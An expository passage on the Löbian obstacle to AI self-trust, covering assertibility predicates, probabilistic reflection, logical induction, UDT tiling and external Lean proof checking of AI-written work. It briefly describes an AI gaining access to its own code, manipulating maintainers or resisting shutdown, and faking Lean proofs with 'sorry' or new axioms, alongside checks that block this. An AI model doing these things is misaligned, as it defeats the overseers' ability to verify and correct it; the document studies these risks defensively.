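### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver first considered agents that act on proofs but don't build successors that act. Such an agent can't rely on an assistant's report that a sentence φ is provable in the agent's own theory, so it has to get the proof and check it. It may even have a short argument that a proof of φ exists when the proof is far too long for anyone to write down. Weaver told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, that such cases are paradoxes only in the sense of being highly counterintuitive, not outright contradictions.

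One could change the agent's rule of action so that if φ permits an action, □φ permits it too. This handles both of these cases but leaves others. An agent might prove "φ, or a proof of φ exists" without being able to prove either half. It would also still lack coherent quantified belief. For example, an agent that uses PA can prove each instance of Goodstein's theorem but not the theorem itself.

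An agent can't safely remove every "it is provable that" from a statement before acting on it. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1. Without the references to proof, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver's solution is a new predicate, written here as Wφ, meaning that φ is assertible, or that a perfect justification for φ exists. It differs from □φ, which refers to the proofs of one fixed theory. His axioms include φ → Wφ but not Wφ → φ. They also let an agent infer Wχ from W(φ → χ) and Wφ, and infer W(for every n, φ(n)) if Wφ(n) holds for every n.

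Let V be a theory that contains PA, these axioms and one more, which states that V's other axioms are assertible. V proves by induction on the lines of a proof that everything V proves is assertible, since the axioms are assertible and each step of reasoning leads from assertible lines to another assertible line. So V proves □φ → Wφ for every φ.

Löb's theorem would apply only if V also proved □φ → φ, and V has no general way to get from Wφ to φ. Adding one would make V inconsistent. Let K be a sentence equivalent to ¬WK, so that K amounts to "this sentence is not assertible". If K were true, WK would follow from φ → Wφ, contradicting K. So V proves ¬K. With WK → K as an axiom, V could derive ¬WK from ¬K. Since ¬WK is equivalent to K, V would then prove both K and ¬K.

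V also has to give up the assumption that, for statements that contain W, either the statement or its negation holds. With that assumption, V would prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

Under the new rule, whenever φ permits an action, Wφ permits it too. This covers all the cases above. V can infer Wφ from "φ, or a proof of φ exists", whichever half is true. If each instance φ(n) has a proof, each is assertible, and so is the statement that φ(n) holds for every n.

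However, the agent never believes φ itself. It acts on Wφ because its designers decided that this was good enough, and whether they were right depends on the axioms they started from. Weaver proved that if those axioms are true, V never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible. V can prove this about a false statement if the axioms are merely consistent. For example, if V is built on PA plus the false axiom that PA proves 0 = 1, it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

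### Successors that act, and successors that only prove

A successor that acts is harder to approve. If it acts only after proving in V that its action leads to the goal, G, the builder can conclude only that G is assertible, but its rule requires a proof of G. Weaver therefore weakened the rule by a different amount for each agent. G is assertible at level 1 if WG holds, at level 2 if WWG holds, and so on. The first agent has to prove that its action makes G assertible at level κ₁, the second at level κ₂ and the third at level κ₃, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on without end. The first agent can then argue as follows.

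1. If the successor acts, it has proved in V that its action makes G assertible at level κ₂.
2. Whatever V proves is assertible, so that statement is assertible.
3. The successor does act, and since φ → Wφ, the fact that it acts is assertible too.
4. So it is assertible that G is assertible at level κ₂. This means that G is assertible at level κ₁, which is what the first agent had to prove.

The builder must also prove that the successor will act at all. Weaver suggests counting a failed search as an acceptable outcome, much like the harmless outcome N in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's design.

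No ordinary whole numbers can serve as κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and the rest, because a whole number can't go down by 1 forever. The equations are still consistent, because any one proof uses only finitely many of them, and a large enough κ₁ satisfies those. Weaver thought of κ₁ as a very large, unspecified number. This approach allows an endless line of agents, but it gives only a weak guarantee, that the goal is assertible at an enormous, unspecified level. He also assumed without proof that his results about V carry over to the theory with these extra numbers.

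He also suggested a much simpler approach, in which the second agent may only prove theorems and not act. For an AI that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may change. Because the first agent makes all the decisions, it no longer has to approve any that it can't foresee. With the new rule, it can act on a report that φ is provable. It can also ask for the proof and check it instead of relying on the report.

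This turns the successor into an outside assistant. In the register example, the assistant would look for the numbers and report 2 and 6 with a proof that they qualify. The original agent would then check the proof and write the numbers. This arrangement doesn't help an agent that wants to replace itself fully, because the original agent still has to take every action.

### Weaker logics of knowledge and belief

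The standard logics of knowledge and belief conflict with Löb's theorem once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes weaker axioms to avoid this conflict. The agent still knows only truths, believes whatever it knows and never believes a contradiction. The paper removes positive introspection, the axiom that an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ, along with the corresponding axiom for knowledge. It also removes negative introspection, which would make an agent aware of everything it doesn't know or believe, because keeping it would bring positive introspection back.

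Two new axioms tie belief to evidence. In the stronger logic, an agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. The weaker logic requires only that the agent does not know that it fails to know φ.

Such an agent can know something without being able to infer that it knows it. It also can't go from believing φ to believing that it believes φ, so it has no general way to review its own conclusions. The paper presents these limits as realistic modesty for agents with incomplete information.

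Without introspection, the usual proof of Löb's theorem fails, but a simpler argument still shows that both logics are inconsistent. The logician Richard Montague published a result of this kind in 1963. Here Kφ means "the agent knows φ", and M is a sentence equivalent to ¬KM, so M amounts to "the agent does not know this sentence".

1. If the agent knew M, then M would be true, because the agent knows only truths. But M says that the agent does not know it. So the agent does not know M.
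2. That is what M says, so M is a theorem of the logic.
3. The agent knows every theorem of the logic, so it knows M, which contradicts line 1.

Both logics contain the two principles that this argument uses. The paper states that agents must be able to handle self-referring sentences, so the logics would have to give up one of the principles. The paper considers dropping the principle that knowledge is always true, but rejects this on the grounds that it would go against the whole history of Western philosophy.

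The repair also wouldn't help an agent that acts on proofs. That agent can't drop □φ → □□φ, the counterpart of positive introspection, because PA can prove that it holds for ordinary proofs. The paper's logics also describe a different kind of agent, one that doesn't build successors and has no rule for acting.

### How the repairs meet the four requirements

No consistent theory meets the strict form of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirements of coherent quantified belief and reflective trust. The table shows what each repair achieves instead.

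| Repair | Indefinite tiling | Coherent quantified belief | Reflective trust | Naturalistic trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theories that each trust the next | Yes, but may put off a task forever | Only for what a later theory proves | Only if the later self uses a later theory | Only for machines that use a later theory |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes, for goals that divide into steps | Only if κ > 0 | Only if κ > 0 | Only if κ > 0 |
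| Assertibility, successor acts | Yes, with a weaker guarantee | Assertible, not believed | Assertible, not believed | Assertible, not believed |
| Assertibility, successor only proves | No, the first agent takes every action | Enough to act on, not to believe | Enough to act on, not to believe | Enough to act on, not to believe |
| Löb-safe logics | Not addressed | Not addressed | Only by an axiom that leads to a contradiction | Only by an axiom that leads to a contradiction |

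Parametric polymorphism comes closest to letting an agent trust its successors when the agent's only aim is to keep something safe. All agents in this approach use the same theory, and that theory proves nothing false.

### Requiring a proof with every modification

In an online discussion in 2013, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on AI and program verification, questioned whether any of this was necessary. An AI could simply require a proof that each proposed change to its code is safe. It would have to reject safe changes that can't be proved safe, but he didn't consider that a great loss. No method can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, but the AI chooses its own changes and can choose ones that are easy to reason about.

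He suggested that the AI could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and record every possible move between groups. It would then have a finite diagram to check. He noted that such techniques had been very successful with fairly complex systems.

Fallenstein replied that requiring a proof with each modification was exactly where MIRI's work had started. Steinhardt's proposal seemed safe because anyone reading it assumes that a change proved safe is in fact safe. People can assume this about the AI's theory, but the AI can't assume it about its own, which it would need to do when designing a successor that follows the same rule. This obstacle has nothing to do with programs being too hard to analyse. The first AI can't examine the millionth in detail, because a much smarter AI will have built it on principles the first doesn't understand. It has to argue that the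 millionth will be safe because each AI in the line builds only safe ones.

They were talking about different proofs. Another participant in the discussion imagined an AI that replaces one of its sorting routines with a faster one. A proof that both routines always return the same list is enough to justify this change. The AI can check the proof before it accepts the change, and the proof makes no claim about any other proof. The same is true of Steinhardt's finite diagram. He was right about changes of this kind, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to them.

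The obstacle does arise when the new code will act on proofs or use them to accept further changes. The AI can still accept changes case by case, asking for a proof that the new code is safe and checking every line, but that proof has to establish in advance that proofs nobody has written yet will have true conclusions. For this kind of change, Fallenstein was right that Steinhardt's rule leads to the obstacle.

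The participants did not settle which kind of change matters in practice. Steinhardt asked for a concrete example and said that everything he had seen in program analysis suggested the opposite. Fallenstein could offer toy models in which an agent knows an exact logical description of its world, but she said she could not describe a real self-rewriting AI that runs into the obstacle because she could not describe any real general AI. She based her case on the expectation that such a system would need something very like formal proof to be confident enough in most of its changes.

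Designers could also keep Steinhardt's rule for a long line of successors by installing a checker that no AI in the line can change, and requiring every action and every rewrite to pass through it with a separate proof. The millionth AI would then have to supply proofs about its own actions, and the first AI would not need to reach any conclusions about the millionth. The designers would still have to trust the checker's theory in advance, but they can do so from outside the theory, where Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it.

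## Whether logic describes how an agent thinks

Fallenstein could not point Steinhardt to a real AI that would run into the Löbian obstacle, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had not claimed that there would be one. They did not hold that the obstacle would block the development of AI, since a company can let a system rewrite itself without proving anything, and they did not hold that real agents would be theorem provers. The case for studying proving agents is less direct. It has four premises:

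1. Capable agents will build successors, or become them by changing themselves.
2. They will have to judge these successors without being able to predict their particular choices.
3. Proof is the clearest model of justified confidence.
4. A difficulty in the clearest model points to a difficulty for realistic agents.

If all four are true, research on proving agents can uncover a problem before anyone builds an agent that suffers from it.

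### Successors that nobody can predict

The first premise could fail if designers kept an AI away from its own code and left the design of the next system to people. Demski and colleagues think the question deserves study anyway. A powerful AI might gain access to its code, or to the numbers that make up its neural network, even if its designers believe they have prevented this. It could also change its own future by manipulating the people who maintain it. Even an agent that never rewrites anything has a later self whose decisions it might want to settle in advance, so the premise requires very little to be true.

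The second premise is the Vingean principle. A weak chess player can be sure that a grandmaster will beat him without being able to predict any of her moves. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) included this problem, under the name Vingean reflection, in MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They described it as the study of reliable ways to reason about agents more intelligent than the reasoner.

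Putting every action of the successor through a fixed checker would avoid the problem, but only if someone can write down beforehand which actions are acceptable, and if checking an action is much easier than choosing one. Both conditions hold for the two registers. It is much less clear that they hold for a successor that has to run a company or design another AI. So the second premise applies to successors that act on their own judgement, and someone who can manage without such successors doesn't have to accept the premise.

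### Proof as a model of confidence

Soares and Fallenstein started with formal models because a system can pass its tests for reasons its designers don't understand. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. The search would not have found this solution in a simulation of only the parts of the board that seemed relevant.

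They concluded that designers of a smarter-than-human system need to understand precisely what problem it is meant to solve and why the practical system should solve it. Work on stating the problem can begin now, but work on why a practical system should succeed has to wait until such systems exist.

Like Yudkowsky, they used chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He knew of Charles Babbage's calculating machine and saw that gears can carry out a calculation in which each step necessarily follows from the one before. In chess, the position on the board doesn't determine the next move, so Poe concluded that no machine could play it. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a machine lays out all possible continuations as a branching tree and works back from the ends to find the best move.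 Nobody can build the full tree, but practical chess programs rest on the same idea, and it would be hard to explain why their shortcuts work without it.

The agenda called program verification absolutely crucial for extremely reliable programs, but left it out mainly because an active community was already working on it.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who was also affiliated with MIRI, argued most directly against the third premise. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he pointed out that AI's recent successes had come after researchers moved from systems based on logic to ones based on statistical learning. In his view, logical certainty requires sacrificing so much efficiency that it prevents intelligent behaviour.

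Hibbard also argued that this certainty is "an illusion". To prove anything about its surroundings, an agent has to assume how likely various environments are before seeing any evidence. It also has to assume that its memory is reliable, which no physical device can guarantee. Because a proof about the world depends on these assumptions, he considered it no more reliable than a statistical estimate. He made an exception for pure mathematics, where a proof doesn't depend on observations.

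Hibbard was right about how AI systems work, and the success of trained networks since then has strengthened his point. But the third premise is only that proof is the clearest case of justified confidence. It doesn't require capable agents to use proofs, or proofs about the world to be certain. Because proof is exactly defined, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could show which step of a builder's argument fails. No comparable definition existed for a statistical system's confidence in its own later conclusions.

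Hibbard's second argument would remove the obstacle even for agents that do use proofs. He adopted an estimate that the universe can hold no more than about 10¹²⁴ bits of information over the next trillion years. An agent therefore needs to reason only about finitely many things, and a theory of a finite world avoids Gödel's and Löb's theorems. For example, in an arithmetic that contains only 0, 1 and 2, where 2 + 2 = 1, anyone can settle a claim about every number by trying three cases. In the same way, a calculation can in principle settle every statement about a finite universe.

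But the calculation would have to cover up to 2 to the power of 10¹²⁴ states, so an agent inside the universe needs shortcuts. Hibbard accepted that somebody must verify them, and that an agent with limited resources may have to search for ordinary proofs and fail to find some. A builder in such a universe is therefore in much the same position as one that faces only proofs up to a fixed length. It can in principle approve its successor by checking everything the successor might prove, but this takes more work than the successor would do, and Hibbard doesn't give a shorter general argument.

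### Replacing proof with probability

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because the obstacle might come from the demand for proof itself. If so, researchers would learn nothing from it about agents that work with probabilities. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, observed that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues started from this observation and added that Armstrong had not shown that probabilistic agents tile.

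The proof of Löb's theorem breaks down at its third line if □φ means that an agent gives φ a probability of at least 99 per cent. The proof relies on distribution, the rule that takes □(φ → ψ) and □φ to □ψ. But if φ → ψ and φ each have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, ψ can have a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. The agent may therefore give ψ a probability of only 98 per cent, which is too low for □ψ.

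This removes one argument against self-trust, but it doesn't show that a reasoner can have self-trust without contradicting itself. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked on this in 2013. They wanted an agent that has beliefs about its own probabilities, and they ran into sentences such as this one:

> S: My probability for S is below one half.

Let S be the sentence "The agent's probability for S is below one half", and suppose the agent always knows its own probabilities exactly. If its probability for S is below one half, it knows that S is true and should give S a probability of 1. If its probability for S is one half or more, it knows that S is false and should give S a probability of 0. The agent therefore can't consistently assign any probability to S.

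Their solution was to let the agent know its own probabilities only to within a margin of error, which can be as small as one likes but never zero. For any sentence φ and any fractions a and b, their reflection principle is:

> If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The P(φ) inside the outer brackets is the agent's own term for its probability. If its probability for φ is 0.7, the agent is certain that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it need not be certain that it is exactly 0.7. The agent can now give S a probability of exactly one half. It knows its probability for S is extremely close to one half, but not whether it is slightly below. Christiano and his co-authors proved that some assignment of probabilities to all sentences obeys the principle.

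Even though this agent knows its own probabilities, it can't always defer to them. S is the statement that the agent's probability for S is below one half. So if the agent learned that it considers S more likely false than true, it would become certain that S is true. No practical machine could compute the agent's probabilities, either.

### Beliefs that no trader can exploit

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor introduced a computable version called logical induction. It extends an older test of rational belief. If someone's probabilities break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that they will accept and are certain to lose money on. Demski and colleagues point out that this test assumes the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the person betting. It is unclear what knowing exactly as much means in mathematics,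 where two people can know the same axioms but one has calculated for longer.

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in φ pays one dollar if φ is true, and the reasoner sets a price for it each day. Traders are computer programs that quickly decide what to buy and sell at these prices. A trader exploits the market if, judged by what the theory has proved so far, its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader exploits the market.

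If a reasoner hasn't had time to compute a distant digit of π, about 10 cents is a reasonable price for a share that pays $1 if the digit is 7. If it kept paying 30 cents for such shares, a simple program could grow rich by selling them to the reasoner, digit after digit.

The criterion also yields a form of self-trust. On the supposition that it will later give φ a probability above 0.9, a logical inductor already gives φ a probability of at least about 0.9. If it regularly gave less, a trader could in effect buy shares in φ today on the condition that their price later rises above 0.9, sell them at the higher price and repeat this indefinitely. To deal with sentences like S, the theorem blurs the threshold slightly, so that a later probability very close to 0.9 counts only in part.

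Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this kind of trust in advance. The reasoner becomes more and more confident that PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than some limit, even when that limit grows far faster than the reasoner's ability to check proofs.

The guarantee holds only in the long run, though. It doesn't specify when a logical inductor's trust in itself becomes reasonable, so an agent that has to decide today whether to build a successor can't rely on it. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. And the guarantee covers only the inductor's trust in its own beliefs, not the decisions that tiling is about.

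### Tiling for an agent that weighs outcomes

Demski and colleagues study agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They treat an agent as a series of selves, one for each moment at which it makes a decision. An earlier self trusts a later one if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify that later self. The agent tiles if its earlier selves trust its later ones.

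This reverses the burden of proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's builder may not build anything until it has a proof in favour, so it refuses when it doesn't know enough. In *Seeking Collaborators*, his call for people to work on the problem with him, Demski asks when one agent will deliberately modify another. Such an agent leaves its successor alone unless it sees something to gain by interfering. The definition also applies between people and AI. One way of stating the alignment problem is to ask whether people have good reason to leave an AI's decisions alone, and another part of the problem is whether an AI will leave alone people who want to shut it down.

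The agents in the 2025 paper use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Under UDT, an agent should take the action it would have wanted to commit to before knowing which situation it would face, so it rates actions by its original probabilities and does not update them on what it has since observed.

In a standard example, Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 45 dollars on average. An agent that updates on seeing heads sees only a loss of 10 dollars and refuses to pay. Before the toss, such an agent would want to rewrite itself so that it pays. A UDT agent pays after heads and has no reason to rewrite itself.

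Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once, specifying what to do in every situation. Demski and colleagues prove that it tiles if a policy's expected utility depends only on how the agent ends up behaving, and not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. They call this assumption Policy Fairness. Without some such assumption, no agent could be sure to tile, since agents could get lower utility just for leaving themselves unmodified.

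The proof is short. Take any policy that includes self-modification, such as a robot changing its own circuits with a soldering iron. Now take a second policy in which the robot only pretends to use the soldering iron, in a way that nobody watching could detect, and afterwards chooses to do everything that the new circuits would have made it do. The two policies produce the same behaviour, so by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility. No self-modifying policy can therefore be strictly better than every policy without self-modification. (It can be equally good, so an agent might still rewrite itself if it breaks ties that way.)

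Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying. UDT 1.1 settles everything in one enormous calculation, so the agent never has to trust itself at another time. It meets the tiling requirement by ignoring the Vingean principle.

### Trusting a decision before making it

Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, is closer to what the Vingean principle requires. It chooses a response only to its current situation and stays uncertain about what it will do in others. That uncertainty can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second, though it knows each time which press it is making. It gets 10 dollars for green both times, 5 dollars for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks each time that there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other self presses red, it presses red both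 times and gets 5 dollars instead of 10. Such an agent would want to change itself to use UDT 1.1.

Any proof that UDT 1.0 tiles therefore has to exclude such traps. The paper's first attempt assumes outright that whenever some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent rates each individual action in that policy at least as highly as its own action. Tiling follows, but the paper criticizes this approach because the agent then trusts itself only on the basis of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

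Their second attempt has the agent reason about its own way of deciding. The two registers can illustrate it. Suppose the agent will set them in the evening. In the morning it can either leave itself alone or solder in an instruction that will make it write 2 and 6. The theorem has five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: soldering fixes exactly one response in another situation, and that response doesn't involve more soldering.
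- Fine-Grained Fairness: soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder and then writing 2 and 6 anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent compares every pair of a morning action and an evening action. It expects to do at least as well if its evening self takes whatever action belongs to the best pair as it would with the best pair it can name.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the evening action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
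- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0's rule in the evening, though it needn't know which action the rule will produce.

In mathematics, "argmax" means the option that gives the highest value. The proof compares soldering with the alternatives, and expected utility stays the same or rises at each step.

1. Soldering is worth as much as pretending to solder while the evening self writes 2 and 6 anyway, by Fine-Grained Fairness.
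2. That is worth no more than the best pair of actions in which the morning action is not a self-modification, because nothing beats the best.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best morning action combined with "in the evening I do whatever belongs to the best pair", by Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. By Action Coordination, the evening part can be replaced with "in the evening I do whatever looks best by itself".
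5. The agent already knows that it will do this, by Knowledge of Decision Procedure, so the evening part adds no information and can be dropped.

The remainder is the value of the best morning action without soldering. Soldering is worth no more than that, so the agent doesn't strictly prefer it. The agent reaches this conclusion without predicting what it will write in the evening, as the Vingean principle requires.

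Step 3 is the weak point. Suppose the agent can tell that writing 2 and 6 is worth 20 dollars, the most it can earn, but thinks there is a one in ten chance that its evening calculation will pick a bad pair and cost it 1,000 dollars. Leaving the choice to its evening self then has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −82 dollars, so it would rather solder. Faith in Joint Argmax rules out any such doubt in this example, because even a tiny chance of a bad pair brings the expected value below 20 dollars.

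So the assumption comes close to assuming what the theorem is meant to show. The agent has to value its decision as highly as if it knew what it would decide, even when it doesn't. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

The assumption serves the same purpose as step 2 of the argument that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's builder needed, where the builder infers "this action is good" from "my successor has proved that this action is good". Löb's theorem doesn't block an agent that weighs outcomes, but the 2025 paper still has to assume this step rather than prove it.

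### Agents that are unsure of their own calculations

A better theorem would derive the agent's trust in its later decisions from the way it forms beliefs. Demski and colleagues start with logical induction, the obvious candidate, but it fits badly with UDT. A logical inductor's first probabilities can be almost anything because it hasn't yet done much computation, and an agent that always acts on its original probabilities would have to keep using them.

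They want the agent to fall back on its original probabilities only when it has a reason to, and they illustrate this with a change to Omega's game. The coin is now biased, every bias is equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If, after tails, Omega predicts what the agent would have done had it seen these same practice tosses and then heads, the agent should learn from them and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay as if the coin were fair. The agent should learn from the evidence exactly when Omega's prediction takes it into account.

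This is harder to apply to the results of thinking than to coin tosses. As the agent thinks, it "observes" its own changing list of probabilities, and a sentence that spells out the whole list is much longer than any sentence to which the agent has so far given a probability. Sam Eisenstat extended logical induction to such long sentences in unpublished work, which the paper describes in an appendix. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that this and a few further conditions would let a version of UDT 1.0 tile.

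How much an updateless agent should learn is still an open question. According to *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a wiki page that Demski edited in May 2026, UDT works well in clearly defined problems to which the agent gave a high probability from the start, but in some senses it does not learn. The page lists proposals that would let the agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

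*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* raises a more basic objection. Supporters of UDT argue that if an agent with some other decision theory would rewrite itself to follow UDT, its designers should have used UDT from the start. The post rejects this as premature tiling, because a theory of agency should tell people how to build agents that perform well. The objection has force, since tiling is worth having only in an agent that is already worth preserving. An agent that doesn't care about any outcome has no reason to modify itself, so it tiles perfectly.

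### Description, idealisation or test case

Calling a proving agent a model of how an agent thinks can mean three things. One is that it describes how existing AI systems think. That is wrong for the reasons Hibbard gave, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff didn't claim it.

An idealisation describes what practical systems would do if they had unlimited time and memory. Shannon's tree is an idealisation of chess, because a chess program searches part of the tree, and more of it when given more time. Proving agents aren't idealisations of trained networks in this sense, because a network given more time may produce better answers but doesn't come any closer to refusing to act without a proof. A logical inductor is a better candidate, since it starts with rough guesses and its probability for each theorem of its theory approaches 1 as it keeps calculating.

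A proving agent can also be a simplified test case, precise enough for researchers to find the exact step at which an argument for trust fails. The fourth premise then has to be tested separately for each difficulty they find. The steady loss of mathematical strength from one generation to the next appears to come from the demand for proof, and the 2025 theorems contain nothing like it. Those theorems do include the need for trust in advance, in the form of Faith in Joint Argmax, so this difficulty with the proving agents of 2013 also affects agents that don't use proofs.

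## How proofs check an AI's work from outside

An agent that builds a successor has to decide whether to trust it before the successor has proved anything. People who check an AI's work from outside can wait for the proof. They proceed as follows:

1. People choose a theory T and write a specification, the formal statement of what the AI's work has to satisfy.
2. An AI produces the work, such as a program, along with a candidate proof in T that the work meets the specification.
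3. A checker decides whether the candidate is a valid proof in T of the right statement.
4. If the candidate passes, people use the work. If it fails, they discard the work or have the AI try again.

A rejection doesn't show that the work is faulty, because a correct program can come with a bad proof. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) points out that a failed proof is evidence about the search for proofs, not about the program. Showing that a program is faulty requires a separate proof. In one of the paper's examples, a program should add 1 to every number in a list and then take the average, but it adds 1 only once, to the total. For a list of two zeros, it returns ½ instead of the required 1, and a checker can confirm this counterexample.

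### What people have to trust

People who act on an accepted proof rely on four things:

- The specification. The checker can't tell whether it expresses what people want.
- The axioms and rules of T. If T is unsound, a valid proof can end in a false statement.
- The checker. A programming error might make it accept an invalid proof.
- The hardware. A fault could turn a no into a yes. If the work is a program, the computer that runs it also has to behave as the proof assumes.

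Proof checkers don't have to rely on the AI or on its reasoning. Only a valid proof passes, whether the AI is honest or deceptive. An MIT thesis by Yao (2026), *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reproduces part of a response in which Claude Opus 4.7 struggled with a proof for about 960 lines, wrote "Still stuck. OK submitting" and then gave an answer. Only the answer went to the checker, so the 960 lines had no effect on the verdict.

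Proof assistants such as Lean keep their checker, called the kernel, small so that people can inspect it. The kernel sits inside a much larger body of software that helps find proofs. Yao traces this design to Stanford LCF, a system from the early 1970s.

Whoever sets up the check also has to stop the AI from faking a proof or changing the specification. Lean accepts the word "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof, so that mathematicians can work on one part at a time, and it lets users add axioms. An AI could use either to "prove" anything. Yao's test program rejects every answer that contains "sorry", a new axiom or one of several commands that bypass Lean's checks. It also pastes each answer into a fresh copy of the specification, so the AI can't alter what it has to prove.

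### Why Löb's theorem does not interfere

Once the checker has confirmed that a text proves φ in T, someone who reasons in T can copy the text into their own work. Its last line is φ, so they don't need the statement □φ → φ to conclude φ.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's builder did need it, because it had to approve its successor before any proof existed.

Löb's theorem still applies when a checker uses T, but it doesn't stop the checker from accepting proofs. By the theorem, T proves □φ → φ only if it already proves φ. Once the checker has a proof of φ, φ meets this condition. The checker can accept any number of proofs this way, one at a time, because each proof justifies its own conclusion. Only the belief that T is sound is needed in advance, and the designers get it by examining the axioms.

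The arrangement also avoids the loss of mathematical strength from one generation to the next. A later AI can submit its proofs in the same theory as an earlier one, because neither has to approve the other. People can also choose a strong theory at the start, such as Lean's, which is much stronger than PA and proves Goodstein's theorem. A checker using Lean's theory could accept the program that runs a Goodstein sequence before writing 2 and 6, which an agent using PA had to refuse.

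### The two registers, checked from outside

The specification for the two registers is x + y = 8 and x × y = 12. Suppose an AI proposes 2 and 6. PA has the axioms x × 0 = 0 and x × y′ = (x × y) + x, so a proof can start from 2 × 0 = 0 and add 2 six times to reach 2 × 6 = 12. A similar calculation gives 2 + 6 = 8. The checker accepts the proof, and the computer writes the numbers.

Suppose the AI proposes 3 and 5. It can prove that 3 + 5 = 8, but if PA is consistent, any attempted proof of 3 × 5 = 12 breaks a rule. The checker finds the faulty line, and the registers stay at 0. The people who run the checker have to believe that PA is consistent, but unlike A1, they don't have to prove it in PA.

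A pocket calculator could check a single pair just as well. Proof becomes more useful when the AI supplies a program that has to work for many inputs. Suppose the required sum s and product p change from day to day, and the AI proposes this program:

```
for x from 0 to s:
    y := s − x
    if x × y = p:
        write x and y into the registers
        stop
```

Under the specification, the program must stop for all whole numbers s and p. When it stops, the registers must hold a pair with sum s and product p if one exists, and zeros otherwise.

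1. The loop has at most s + 1 passes, so the program comes to an end.
2. In every pass y is s − x, so x + y = s.
3. The program writes x and y only if x × y = p, and it stops straight afterwards. So any pair it writes has the right sum and product.
4. If a suitable pair exists, its first number lies between 0 and s. The loop reaches that number unless it has already stopped at another suitable pair. So the program writes a pair whenever there is one.
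5. If there is no suitable pair, the program writes nothing, and the registers keep the zeros they started with.

A formal version has many more lines but the same structure. The checker accepts the program without running it. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, while tests could cover only some. For s = 8 and p = 12, the program rejects 0 and 8, then 1 and 7, and writes 2 and 6.

### Mathematical results

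In pure mathematics, the specification is the statement of a theorem, so people don't have to describe any part of the physical world. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems uses the simplest form of this arrangement. It lists hard theorems without proofs, and outside participants submit the proofs. Axiom Prover, from the start-up Axiom Math, leads with 264 problems solved.

Most AI-written mathematics starts as ordinary prose, which a checker can't process. A person or an AI, often the same AI that wrote the proof, then has to formalise it by rewriting it in a language such as Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results that an early version of its Astra model obtained in the summer of 2026. The model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalised all ten proofs. Finding the solutions cost about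 $2,000 in computing at OpenAI's prices. According to Quartz (2026), each problem had been open for at least ten years, and the Lean files contain no "sorry", the placeholder Lean uses for a missing proof.

In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that AI agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and check it. Formalising therefore took about a sixth of the total time. (A Cambridge team later found that the Lean proof differs from the written one, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.)

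On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. It mentions Lean versions of "many of the proofs" but gives no number.

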